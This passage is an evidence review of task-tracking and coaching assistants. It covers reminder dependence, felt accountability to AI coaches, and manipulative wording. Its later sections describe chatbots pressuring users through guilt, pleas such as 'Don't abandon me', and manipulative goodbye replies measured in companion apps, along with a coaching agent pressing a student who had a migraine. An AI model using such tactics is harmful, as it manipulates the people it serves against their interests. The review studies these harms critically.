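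At 6:30 every morning, all the pupils, including the control group, got a notification asking them to open a separate study app and answer some questions. The reminder was an extra screen after those questions. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a specific reminder to a general daily prompt, and it cannot show how the children would have behaved without any prompt.

This arrangement also makes it harder to compare reminded and unreminded days. Pupils who did not open the study app could not see the reminder, and the researchers counted those days as unreminded. On average, pupils missed about 4 of their 16 reminders this way. A child who ignores one learning app on a busy day may well ignore the other, so the unreminded days probably included a disproportionate number of days when pupils were unlikely to use either app.

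A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Excluding the days set aside for tests, each pupil had about 12 reminded days and 20 unreminded ones. The pupil had opened the study app on all 12 reminded days. If pupils skipped the app equally often whether or not a reminder was waiting, they had opened it on only about 12 of the 20 unreminded days. If reminders had no effect, and pupils studied on 69% of the days when they opened the app and 47% of the days when they did not, the rate for unreminded days would be (12 × 69% + 8 × 47%) / 20, or about 60%.

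The 47% is a plausible assumption, and it would produce the entire 9-point gap even if the reminders had no effect. The comparison between the two whole groups avoids this problem because it includes every study day for every pupil, but its result was not statistically significant.

The trial is therefore better evidence that simple tests overstate the benefits of reminders than that reminders cause dependence. The pupils kept using the vocabulary app for 18 days after the study app and its reminders stopped. Comparing the two groups over those days would have been close to a test of what happens when reminders are withdrawn, but the published comparisons cover only the first 36 days.

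### When the alert becomes the cue

Research on habits suggests why reminders might make people dependent on them. Psychologists define a habit as a learned link between a cue and an action, so that the cue triggers the action with little thought. The link grows stronger each time a person repeats the action in the same circumstances. Someone who always flosses after brushing their teeth will eventually start flossing without deciding to.

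Suppose a phone alert prompts someone to floss at ten o'clock each night. Some nights they have already brushed their teeth, and on others they are still watching television. Only the alert is consistent, so they learn to floss in response to it rather than after brushing. If the alerts stop, the flossing may stop too, even after months of regular practice.

*Beyond self-tracking and reminders* (Stawarz, Cox and Blandford, 2015) reported results that fit this account. In a four-week study, relying on reminders helped people repeat a new behaviour but hindered it from becoming a habit. Cues based on events in the person's day made the behaviour more automatic. The researchers also reviewed 115 habit apps, which concentrated on tracking and reminders and did not support event-based cues.

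A year later, *Don't Kick the Habit* (Renfree, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) looked at what happens when people stop using such an app. It drew on interviews with 16 current or former users of Lift, an app for ticking off habits, setting reminders and building "streaks" of consecutive days. Most said Lift had helped them change some behaviour. They tended to succeed with small, specific actions, such as five push-ups, and often with ones they had added to an existing routine, as the habit account would predict.

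All 16 participants had stopped using Lift at some point, temporarily or for good, and several said that their new behaviours had lapsed when they stopped. One man's morning routine slipped, and he thought he had probably put on weight. Another participant avoided the app because it showed that some habits were going badly, and then gave up the other habits it had been supporting.

These accounts are hard to interpret because many of the breaks coincided with a new job, a house move or a stressful period. Such events can interrupt both exercise and app use, so the person might have stopped exercising even if they had kept the app. Renfree and colleagues recognise this, but they had no comparison group to settle it. The interviews do show that people readily abandon these tools, often just when life becomes difficult, so a behaviour that lasts only while the person uses the app is fragile.

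*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) tested reminders more directly. Adults in Switzerland each chose a daily event, such as finishing lunch, and planned to take a 15-minute brisk walk after it. For the next 105 days, an app randomly determined whether to send a reminder shortly before the planned walk. It also randomly determined whether to set a commitment task, in which the person wrote a sentence committing to the walk and rated how important it was to them. Each evening, participants rated from 1 to 5 how automatic the walk had become.

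Walking after the chosen event strengthened the habit a little. Neither reminders alone (−0.05 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.00) nor the commitment task alone (−0.03 points) had a significant effect on habit strength. Combining them gave a score 0.06 points higher than those two estimates would predict, and Baretta and colleagues tentatively conclude that the two techniques work when people receive them together.

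That conclusion goes further than the results support. If we ignore small changes over time, the three estimates add up to −0.02, so habits were about as strong on days with both techniques as on days with neither. The 0.06 was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed walking itself from the model.

The main analysis covered only 24 of the 40 people who began the 105 days, because the other 16 had left too many ratings blank. An analysis of all 40 found that reminders had a negative effect on habit strength, as the habit account predicts. But unlike the vocabulary trial, HabitWalk had no group that never received reminders; everyone got them on about half of the days. If reminders were weakening people's habits equally on all days, comparing one day with the next would not detect it.

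Habits may also matter less than this account assumes. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, notes that in some studies the gains from forming a habit faded over time, and that some researchers doubt whether complex behaviours can become fully automatic. In the main HabitWalk analysis, only 7 of the 24 people scored above the midpoint of the habit scale after 15 weeks of practising a single walk.

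Many of the tasks an assistant tracks will never become habits anyway. Filing last year's tax form, for example, happens only once, unlike a training run, which happens several times a week. With one-off tasks, the user is more likely to lose a general routine, such as checking a diary every Sunday evening for what is due. The habit studies followed particular behaviours and did not measure such routines.

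### Ways to reduce dependence

If phone alerts can displace the cues in daily life, one remedy is to strengthen those cues. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links an action to a particular event: "When I finish lunch, I will go for a walk." Nobbe and colleagues describe a related experiment by Breitwieser and colleagues, in which pupils' vocabulary practice declined less over time if the researchers had prompted them to make such a plan. Reminders of the plan and of the benefits of spaced study increased their practice further.

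This suggests that what a reminder draws attention to may matter. "Study now" draws a pupil's attention to the phone, while "Remember your plan to study after dinner" draws it to dinner, which will still happen every evening after the reminders stop. For the tax form, the assistant could use Monday's message to ask when the user expects to have a free half-hour with the receipts, and mention that time in any later message.

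HabitWalk is a reason for caution because its reminders did not strengthen participants' habits, even though all of them had made if-then plans and the reminders named the event they had chosen. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, since Breitwieser's team measured how often pupils practised and Baretta's measured how automatic a walk felt, and people can do something more often without it becoming automatic.

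An assistant could also gradually phase out its reminders. Nobbe and colleagues recommend this as the ideal, with reminders becoming rarer while the person studies just as often, but they did not test it. For example, an assistant could remind someone about every training run for two weeks, then about every other run, and then only after they had missed one. Software that already tracks whether people complete their tasks could adjust how quickly the reminders fade for each person.

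Fading could also go wrong if users aren't told about it. The pupils in the vocabulary trial received reminders on about half of their study days and could not easily predict which ones, much like someone halfway through an unannounced fade. If the reminders did harm those pupils, such a fade might cause the same harm. Nobbe and colleagues distinguish people who set their own reminders or know the schedule from people who trust blindly in a schedule they cannot see. An assistant that plans to send fewer reminders should therefore tell users so, and tell them what they now need to keep track of.

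Teaching people how good their memory is could remedy low confidence. The training in Engeler and Gilbert's experiment was meant to do this. Before each practice round, 58 participants predicted how many special circles they would get right, and afterwards they saw how close they had come. These participants underestimated their unaided memory by less than 1 percentage point on average, compared with about 15 points in the untrained group.

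The training did not make participants use fewer reminders. The trained group switched to reminders 1.6 points too early, and the untrained group 1.2 points too early. Better self-knowledge may not be enough to reduce people's use of reminders when reminders are still available and easier, particularly for participants whose pay did not depend on their score.

Specific advice has worked better. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the bias disappeared when researchers told participants whether memory or reminders would probably earn them more points in the choice they faced. A task-tracking assistant could offer similar advice based on its records. For example, if a user had gone for their last six runs before the reminder arrived, the assistant could tell them so and suggest turning the reminder off. Whether people would follow such advice outside a points game is unknown.

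### When lasting reliance makes sense

All these remedies assume that people would be better off with fewer reminders, which is often untrue. Gilbert and colleagues think fears of lasting harm from memory tools are overstated. They argue that modern versions of the worry that external aids weaken the mind, which people have had since Socrates, predict long-term harm from short-term evidence. They also describe an experiment in which using reminders did not affect people's later unaided memory, at least in the short term.

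Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but it also applies to reassuring results. A short laboratory experiment with circles cannot show what happens to someone who lets an assistant manage their commitments for a year. Intact memory also doesn't rule out dependence. The pupils in the vocabulary trial presumably had the same memory on days with and without reminders, but the reminders may have changed whether they started studying without a prompt.

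Gilbert and colleagues argue more convincingly that refusing help also has drawbacks. Cutting forgetting from 45% to 5% is a very large improvement, and few people would accept missing more medical appointments in order to exercise their memory. Offloading can even help people remember other things. In some experiments, people who had saved one list of words to an external store remembered the next list better.

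In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants were much more likely to set reminders for the intentions that would earn them the most money. This is sensible as long as the reminders work. If they fail, people may remember only the things that matter least. A user whose assistant breaks down might remember to buy milk but forget the tax form. This risk is a good reason to keep a second copy of important deadlines elsewhere, but a weaker reason to avoid reminders.

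For some older people, using too few reminders is a greater danger than depending on them. In one experiment, participants aged 65 to 84 remembered fewer intentions than younger adults when they had no help. When both groups could set reminders, the older group set only slightly more and still performed worse. The older participants had also overestimated their own memory. An older person who avoids reminders to keep their mind active may be giving up an effective tool. Because people tend to stick with a strategy, they may also find it harder to start using reminders later, when they need them more.

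*Using an interactive digital calendar with mobile phone reminders by senior people* (Baric, Andreassen and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiences of 20 Swedish pensioners, aged 66 to 85, who used a calendar called RemindMe for six weeks. The calendar sends reminders by text message and asks for a yes or no in reply. The participants said that receiving and answering the messages helped them do more everyday activities and gave them a greater sense of independence and control. Some, however, associated the calendar with ageing, memory loss and dependence.

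The study relied on group discussions with volunteers, only three of whom reported memory problems, so it cannot show how much RemindMe improved anyone's memory for appointments. But it does show that relying on a reminder can make a person feel more independent. That feeling probably depends partly on who decides what the reminders are for. RemindMe users could invite a relative or a professional to schedule them, which some people would welcome and others would resent.

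People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may also have good reasons to keep relying on an assistant, because many have persistent difficulty starting tasks and judging time. Deshmukh (2025), in *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity*, surveyed about 25 people with ADHD, mostly in technology and design jobs, while designing an AI assistant for work. Many found calendars and to-do lists too limiting or too passive. Several wanted quiet, adjustable help that responded to how they were working, rather than alerts at fixed times. The survey is evidence of what some people want, but the paper only proposes a design and does not test whether the assistant would help.

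This kind of reliance is not necessarily dependence. Someone with a poor memory who often missed their tablets before they had a reminder, and misses them again when it fails, is in the same position as a user who always filed forms late. They need a more reliable reminder. Phasing out the reminder to build independence would risk their health for a skill they may be unable to develop.

The same daily message can therefore suit one user for life and hold another back after a month. An assistant can't reliably tell these users apart from its logs, since both complete the task when the message arrives. The simplest solution is for the assistant to ask, when the reminder begins, whether the user hopes to manage without it eventually, and to ask again from time to time.

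## How feeling answerable to an AI changes behaviour

A phone alert that reads "tax form" reminds the user of a task. When an assistant asks how the form is going, the user also has a question to answer, which is awkward if they have done nothing since Monday. Many people would do some of the work to avoid that awkwardness. Feeling answerable can therefore change the behaviour even of someone who doesn't need a reminder.

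The feeling of being answerable usually builds up in stages. A person tells someone else about a goal, so they can no longer quietly drop it. The listener shows interest, perhaps by asking why the goal matters or what the first step will be, and then announces a check-in, such as "I'll ask you about it on Wednesday." The person can now imagine that conversation and prepares for it by making progress or thinking of an excuse.

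The usual explanation for why people might feel answerable to software comes from research that Clifford Nass and colleagues began in the 1990s under the name "computers are social actors". They found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers that display social cues, such as natural language. People do this largely out of habit, even though they know the computer is a machine. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions and promises to check in displays far more of these cues than a computer did in the 1990s.

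In the tax-form case, the user mentioned their tax form, but the assistant never told them that it would ask about the form on Wednesday. Research on human coaches suggests that this omission matters.

### When being watched helps

Many people who start an online health programme soon stop using it, but they tend to stay longer if a human coach supports them. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes a model to explain this and sets out the conditions under which accountability helps.

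In their model, the person helps set the expectations and knows in advance how the coach will monitor them. The coach explains the purpose of the monitoring and attaches no threat to it. The person also sees the coach as competent and well-meaning, and gets something useful in return for reporting back. If these conditions aren't met, monitoring can backfire, because people who feel someone is trying to control them may do less of what that person wants in order to recover their sense of freedom.

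This timing is particularly relevant to an assistant that infers commitments. Mohr and colleagues argue that people who know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves are more likely to examine their own behaviour, while people who find out only when they are asked tend to defend what they have already done. The tax-form user is in the second position on Wednesday. They may well reply with reasons why the form could not have been started yet, and may come to believe those reasons after writing them down.

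Studies of workplaces and laboratories fairly consistently find that people do more when they answer for the steps they take than when they answer for the outcome. Accountability for outcomes mostly causes distress and lowers effort, because people feel they must do better without having any more control over the result. It is therefore better for a coach to ask "Did you find half an hour for the receipts?" than "Is the form finished?"

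This advice is plausible, but in 2011 it was a set of hypotheses. Mohr and colleagues drew mainly on organisational psychology and had not tested the model in health programmes. The model also concerns whether people keep using a programme, not whether they achieve anything by using it.

Later tests have complicated the model. A 2014 trial, *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, gave some users telephone coaching based on it. The coached users did not feel significantly more accountable than the others, although many participants had dropped out and the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Users without a coach felt moderately accountable. The researchers suggest that the website, with its weekly self-monitoring and human tone, or taking part in a study may have been enough to make them feel that way.

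Mohr and colleagues believed that accountability required another person's presence, even if only by email. They had good evidence that automated reminders worked less well than people did. But automated support in 2011 could not hold a conversation, so this is weak evidence about chatbots that can.

### A trial of an AI career coach

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested such a chatbot in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month in one of three ways.

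One group just typed in their goals. Another first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, priorities and the activities that energised them. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet and is unrelated to the open-source assistant of the same name. These conversations lasted 22 minutes on average.

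Immediately afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I would be held accountable for achieving my goal". About two weeks later they rated their progress. The table gives the averages for the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| Measure | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
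| Felt accountability after the session (1 to 7, calculated from reported differences) | 3.14 | 3.44 | 3.95 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks (1 to 7) | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| How far the goals were the person's own (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |

People who talked to the coach reported more progress than people who had no support (d = 0.33, p = 0.016). An effect of this size means the average person in the coached group reported more progress than about 63% of the unsupported group, a modest but useful gain from one conversation.

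The coach did not clearly outperform the questionnaire (d = 0.08, p = 0.54), so most of the benefit may have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals, which requires no AI. But the comparison may slightly underrate the coach, because the people who finished the questionnaire may have been unusually diligent. Of the 84 people who failed to complete the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because they had to spend 20 minutes on it.

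Felt accountability, by contrast, was higher with the coach than with either no support (d = 0.68) or the questionnaire (d = 0.43). The questionnaire covered much the same topics as the coach, so the conversation itself evidently added to the feeling. Even so, the coached group's average was just below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not feel strongly answerable to Leon.

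The coach did not make people's goals more their own. Schimpf and colleagues measured this by asking how much people pursued each goal out of interest or because they valued it, then subtracting how much they pursued it out of guilt or because of outside demands. The three groups scored about the same.

### Whether accountability caused the progress

The title of the trial credits social accountability with the improvement. This rests on a mediation analysis, which tries to work out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

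- Having the coach instead of the questionnaire raised felt accountability by 0.51 points.
- Among people with the same kind of support, each extra point of felt accountability went with 0.29 points more progress.

The product is 0.51 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15 points of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.31. The total difference in progress between the two groups was 0.11 points, so on this analysis accountability explains all of it.

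The coach very probably caused the 0.51, because people were randomly assigned to talk to it. The other number is weaker evidence of cause, since nobody was randomly assigned to feel more or less accountable. People who felt strongly accountable may also have been more conscientious, or keener to please the researchers, and would then have reported more progress anyway.

The trial contains a hint of this problem. Straight after the session, participants also rated how likely they were to recommend the system. That rating correlated more strongly with later progress (0.30) than felt accountability did (0.19), and the two ratings correlated with each other (0.50). Some participants may have been enthusiastic and given high marks for everything. The main analysis did not adjust for enthusiasm, but doing so would also be difficult, since people may like a coach partly because it makes them feel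 accountable.

The analysis also explains a difference that the trial did not reliably find. The coach made a clear difference to progress only when compared with no support, and in that comparison the path through accountability was not statistically significant. Read cautiously, the results suggest that a chatbot can make people feel answerable, and that this may help them make progress.

A related experiment suggests that a chatbot that feels more like a social presence does not necessarily motivate people more. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people set a goal with one of five chatbots, ranging from a basic one that asked two fixed questions to one that offered guidance, suggestions and feedback. The most capable chatbot felt more like a social presence, and people who felt that presence more strongly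 were more committed to their goals. Yet its users were no more committed overall than users of the basic one, and they were significantly less inclined to act. Spelling out the goal in detail may have shown them how much work it involved, or made it feel less like their own. If the researchers had looked only at the effect through social presence, they would have concluded that the chatbot motivated people.

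A more convincing test would randomise the accountability itself, for instance by giving everyone the same coach but telling only half of them to expect a check-in. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné call for trials of this kind, which would isolate the effects of features such as asking for a future commitment.

The trial tested a single session. Over the next two weeks, felt accountability in the coached group fell by 0.63 points, leaving it barely higher than in the questionnaire group (d = 0.09). A task-tracking assistant would send more messages during that time. These might sustain the feeling, or users might learn that nothing happens when they ignore the messages.

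In written feedback, 33% of participants in the unsupported group and 19% in the coached group asked for reminders or check-ins, while fewer than 7% in any group complained that the system was too pushy or unrealistic. But these people had signed up to work on their goals and had not yet experienced repeated follow-up.

### Living with a coach that checks in twice a day

In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI keeps sending messages. Twelve graduate students used PITCH, a coaching agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in Slack for 14 days. Each morning it asked about their plans, and each evening it quoted those plans back and asked how they had gone. The researchers analysed all 336 conversations.

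Five of the twelve students sent PITCH updates that it had not requested. One wrote an hour after the morning check-in to report three finished tasks, adding "having lunch now", as though to explain a pause in the work. Another, who had told PITCH about a planned trip to a farmers' market, wrote back to say that they had cleaned their room instead. Abbas and colleagues interpret these messages as signs of felt accountability, but they did not measure it in this analysis. Some of the students may just have found the chat a handy place to keep a log.

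The students also bargained. When PITCH suggested a five-minute mindfulness break, one student said they had two meetings back to back and agreed to take a few deep breaths between them instead. That evening PITCH asked about the breathing, and the student said it had helped. This is roughly what Mohr's model recommends, since the student knew the expectation and had helped to set it.

Eleven of the twelve participants refused a suggestion at least once. In 39% of refusals they also gave some context, such as a fasting routine that ruled out a snack. People do not normally explain themselves to a calendar, so this supports the idea that users extend social rules to these agents. Giving reasons also makes refusing more effort than swiping away an alarm.

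PITCH was often poor at accepting students' reasons for not working. One morning it asked a student to set aside time for concentrated work, and the student replied that they had a migraine. PITCH said it was sorry and proposed doing the work later. When the student said they would start once they felt better, it asked for one to two hours "immediately after you feel better", and then tried to schedule a time after class. The student finally wrote "No thanks." Another time, a student said that coursework was torturing them, and PITCH expressed sympathy and asked about tasks 5, 6 and 7.

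These exchanges resemble the Sunday message to the tax-form user, in which the software asks after the daughter and then brings up the form. The sympathy makes little difference if the software repeats its request. PITCH was following instructions that gave it a goal for each conversation, and nothing in the exchanges suggests that it was trying to exploit anyone.

Each student used two versions of PITCH, one with the same broad goal every day and one that rotated through specific goals such as exercise or concentrated work. Users agreed more often with the rotating version (in 10.5% of their messages, against 6.6%), but they also refused more often (3.7% against 1.2%). A developer who counted only agreements would judge the rotating version better, even though it was pushier.

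Students also left PITCH's final message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations (32%). Not all of this was resistance, because PITCH always replied, even to a goodbye. One student who typed "Bye" twice got a new farewell each time. The researchers worry that such behaviour by the agent could teach people to ignore it, which would also weaken any useful accountability.

*PITCH* (2025), a companion paper on the same students, reported that their perceived well-being rose as they used the agent. There was no comparison group, so the increase could reflect the time of term or the students' expectations. The sample was also narrow, with twelve paid volunteers, eleven of them in computer science. The study is much more useful as a record of how people respond to follow-up than as a guide to how often each response occurs.

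### A coach that tries not to cause guilt

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing and avoids telling them what to do. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an exercise app around Beebo, an AI coach that uses this style and appears as an animated bee. For four weeks, 26 adults used the app with Beebo and 28 used a version with no language model. Both versions had weekly plans, notifications and a picture of a garden that grew as the user completed planned activities.

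Users of both versions became more active, taking about 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The share who reached the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. The coach, Beebo, gave no clear advantage. The study was too small to detect a modest difference, but on all four measures from participants' watches, the average increase was slightly larger without the coach. Everyone had some version of the app, was paid and answered regular surveys, so the study cannot show how much of the increase came from the app.

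When Jörke and colleagues asked people what had kept them accountable, both groups mostly named the plans, the notifications and the garden, and few people credited the chat. This suggests that an AI doesn't have to behave like a person to make people feel answerable, and that a dated plan and a garden that visibly fails to grow may be enough.

The Beebo coach did change how some people experienced the reminders. Users without it described notifications as reminders, while users with it tended to describe them as messages from Beebo. One liked that "he" asked how the exercise had gone, not whether they had done it. Another said the app, unlike others, had not made them feel pressured or guilty. Users' belief that their activity was good for their health also rose more in the group with Beebo (by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, against 0.8 in the group without it).

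Beebo's gentleness did not suit everyone. One user complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, which a good trainer would not do, and another felt that it was talking them out of exercising. Some people want a coach that pushes them, so a developer could let users choose how firm the assistant is. This would also meet Mohr's condition that people help set the expectations.

### Guilt and one's own reasons

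Self-determination theory, an influential psychological account of motivation, explains why the source of the push might matter. It arranges reasons for acting along a scale, according to how far people experience them as their own. Applied to the tax form, the scale looks like this:

- **External regulation:** the user files the form to avoid a fine.
- **Introjection:** the user files it because they would feel guilty or ashamed if they did not.
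- **Identification:** the user files it because they want their finances in order.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** the user enjoys filling in tax forms.

The last of these is rare, and the theory does not require it. People can endorse a dull task because it serves something they value. Guilt is harder to classify from the outside, because people can feel it when nobody else is present. But people who act from guilt are still obeying a demand, and the theory predicts that they will feel more conflict about the task than people who endorse it.

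A tracker could produce either kind of motivation with similar messages. "You wanted this done before your holiday" reminds the user of their own reason for doing the task, while "You said Friday" mainly reminds them of the obligation. *The digital cumulative complexity model* (2024) applies the theory to digital health support and warns that people may stop using a programme if its messages don't support their autonomy.

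According to Mohr and colleagues, behaviour changes that depend on outside pressure tend to fade once the pressure stops, whereas changes that people have made their own last longer. They also think support can go on too long. Someone who is struggling may welcome a check-in, but someone who already does the task reliably may take it as a sign of control or of doubt about their ability. That person might then do less, and keep up the behaviour less well after the coach leaves. If that is right, an assistant should ask fewer questions as a user improves, to protect their motivation as well as their memory and routines.

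The AI trials neither confirm nor refute this, because the theory's main claim is about what happens over months, after support ends. In the career-coaching trial, people whose goals were more their own did not make more progress over two weeks. Bloom lasted four weeks and did not follow people afterwards.

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reports two older, longer trials with students at a British business school. Each lasted ten months. One compared human coaching with no coaching, and the other compared Vici, a scripted chatbot that predates today's language models, with no coaching. Students rated their success on two goals and the difficulty of each, and the researchers multiplied the ratings to get a score.

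Students with either kind of coach did better than students without one, and those coached by Vici ended with almost the same score (41.1) as those with human coaches (41.2). This suggests that an AI coach can be useful without fluent conversation. But the two trials took place two years apart with different students, only 75 of the 134 students assigned to Vici supplied complete data, and the researchers did not measure whether students felt accountable or guilty.

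In the final three months, the human coaches had stopped but Vici remained available. The human-coached students' lead over their control group shrank from 7.8 points to 3.4 because the control group improved, while the lead of Vici's students over their own control group grew from 4.8 to 6.1. This would fit a benefit that depends on continued contact, but Terblanche and colleagues did not design the trials to test that, and the changes could be due to chance. The human-coached students also kept their score after their coaches left, as one would expect when many of the goals were things a person achieves only once.

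For the tax form, it hardly matters whether the motivation lasts. If guilt gets the form filed on Sunday night, the remaining questions are how unpleasant the experience was and whether such pressure is legitimate. With a training run or a daily practice, the user needs a reason to do it again the next day, possibly without the assistant.

### Hiding failures from a tracker

People who feel answerable can satisfy the listener without doing the task. They can exaggerate, change the subject or stay away. None of these trials compared what users told an AI coach with what they had done, so we don't know how often people lie to one.

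Mohr and colleagues point out that written communication gives people time to manage the impression they make, and they predict that patients will craft messages to please their human coach. With software, a user might feel less embarrassed and be more honest, or might find it easier to lie because no one is hurt.

PITCH's logs contain milder forms of evasion. When PITCH asked one student how the day had gone and whether they had kept to their timetable, the student replied that they were going to take a nap. About 5% of students' messages skipped a question or gave an irrelevant answer. Some of these students were probably tired or distracted, and the logs cannot show which ones were hiding something.

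Bloom offers weak reassurance that having an AI coach doesn't make people exaggerate their activity. Its participants wore watches that recorded their activity and also reported it in surveys. If the coach, Beebo, had made people exaggerate, self-reported activity should have risen more in the group that had it. It rose by almost the same amount in both groups, as the watch data would suggest. But participants gave those reports to the researchers, not to Beebo, and they knew the watches were recording them.

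The evidence for avoidance is clearer. In interviews with users of the habit app Lift, one user described staying away from the app when some habits were going badly. Lift could only display a broken streak. An assistant that asks about the failure gives people a stronger reason to stay away, especially those who are furthest behind, because they have the most to explain.

A false answer also does more damage when the assistant remembers it. If the tax-form user replies "nearly done" on Wednesday to end the conversation, an assistant that treats users' statements as evidence will record the form as nearly done. It may then offer no help with the receipts on Thursday, when the user needs it, and on Friday the user will have to explain both the late form and the earlier answer.

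## How wording, timing and repetition put pressure on users

A user who told the assistant on Wednesday that the tax form was "nearly done" will find almost any message about it uncomfortable on Friday if it is still unfinished. The assistant can ease the discomfort by asking whether there is anything it could look up, or exploit it by writing, "On Wednesday you said it was nearly done." This reminder is true and may well get the form finished, but it pressures the user by making it unpleasant to put the task off again.

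Website and app designers had found most of these ways to pressure users before chatbots could hold a conversation. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interface designs that steer people against their own interests. Many researchers now call them deceptive patterns. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025) describes a later attempt to create a shared vocabulary, in which researchers assessed more than 200 patterns and identified 64 types. Some laws restrict these designs, and benchmarks now test chatbots for several of them.

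According to *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), intent separates a deceptive pattern from ordinary bad design. That test works poorly for a task-tracking assistant, because a language model can write a hurtful sentence that no designer chose. PITCH's attempts to schedule work around a student's migraine burdened the student, though nobody seems to have intended that.

### Guilt and disappointment

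On websites, the usual guilt tactic is "confirmshaming", which makes visitors agree to an unflattering description of themselves in order to refuse an offer. For example, a shop might invite visitors to join its mailing list, and the only way to decline is a button reading something like "No thanks, I prefer paying full price."

A task-tracking assistant could write, "Shall I put the form down as another one that slipped? I know you wanted this year to be different." The assistant can make this pressure more personal than a shop can, because the user supplied both the goal and the history, and people find it hard to dismiss their own words as marketing. A fairer message would mention the goal without judging the user's character.

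Evidence of how such messages affect people is limited. *Streak Creep*, an article from the consultancy The Decision Lab, gives the example of the language app Duolingo telling users that they have made its mascot, Duo, sad. This is an anecdote about wording and doesn't show how learners reacted.

*When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) collected Duolingo users' accounts of how the app's points and competitions affected them. One user described a mood that took away their motivation and left them "paralyzed for weeks". Another said his wife was angry that he was neglecting the housework for the app. These accounts show that the distress can be serious, but they don't show how common it is, because people who write about such experiences are probably not typical users.

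### Appeals to the relationship

Guilt is stronger when someone else seems to be hurt. An assistant might write, "I've been getting your receipts ready all week. Please don't give up on me now." People extend social habits to software, and these can include returning favours and repairing relationships.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways chatbots exploit such habits for the product's benefit. These include starting arguments, isolating users from other people and asking users to look after the chatbot. One interviewee said that their AI companion would suddenly write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. The interviewee sometimes had it generate a different reply, but then felt bad, as though they had ignored what it said.

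General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude frequently praise a request, answer it, and then ask a question that could extend the conversation. In a task-tracking assistant, this subtle form of pressure would give the user one more thing to answer. A user who reports finishing a form might get the reply "Brilliant! Shall we tackle the rest of your paperwork?"

The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI and their diaries, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with characters on Character.ai. They show what chatbots sometimes write, but not how often they write it.

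Under Hiniker and colleagues' definition, a pattern counts only if it leads users to serve the product's interests rather than their own. A plea that gets a user to file a tax form serves the user, so it might not qualify, even though it relies on the same sense of obligation.

### When users say goodbye

A 2025 study of companion apps by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues provides better evidence that emotional appeals change behaviour. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) summarises the study's latest version. The researchers focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, which is an app's last chance to keep them talking.

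The researchers first tested six apps. After four exchanges with a chatbot, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a prepared set, and saved the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, each in a new conversation or from a new account. Two people then coded each reply for six kinds of emotional manipulation.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes contained at least one kind of pressure to stay, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, and including it would lower the overall figure to about 31%. These replies came after very short conversations, so the pressure did not depend on a long relationship with the user. Because the conversations were short and the goodbyes were scripted, the figures do not show how often long-term users receive such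 replies.

To test whether the replies kept people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten more minutes, and the researchers counted the extra seconds, messages and words.

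In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
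| Restrains the user (the character grabs their arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint was the most effective. It produced many times more messages than the neutral reply, but the multiple is large because people who received the neutral reply hardly wrote anything. The actual difference was three or four messages and 82 seconds.

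The researchers asked people how they felt immediately after the chatbot's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, often to object or correct the chatbot. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one in the career-coaching trial, because nobody was randomly assigned to feel curious or angry. A further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer support. After a 15-minute chat, the hint raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

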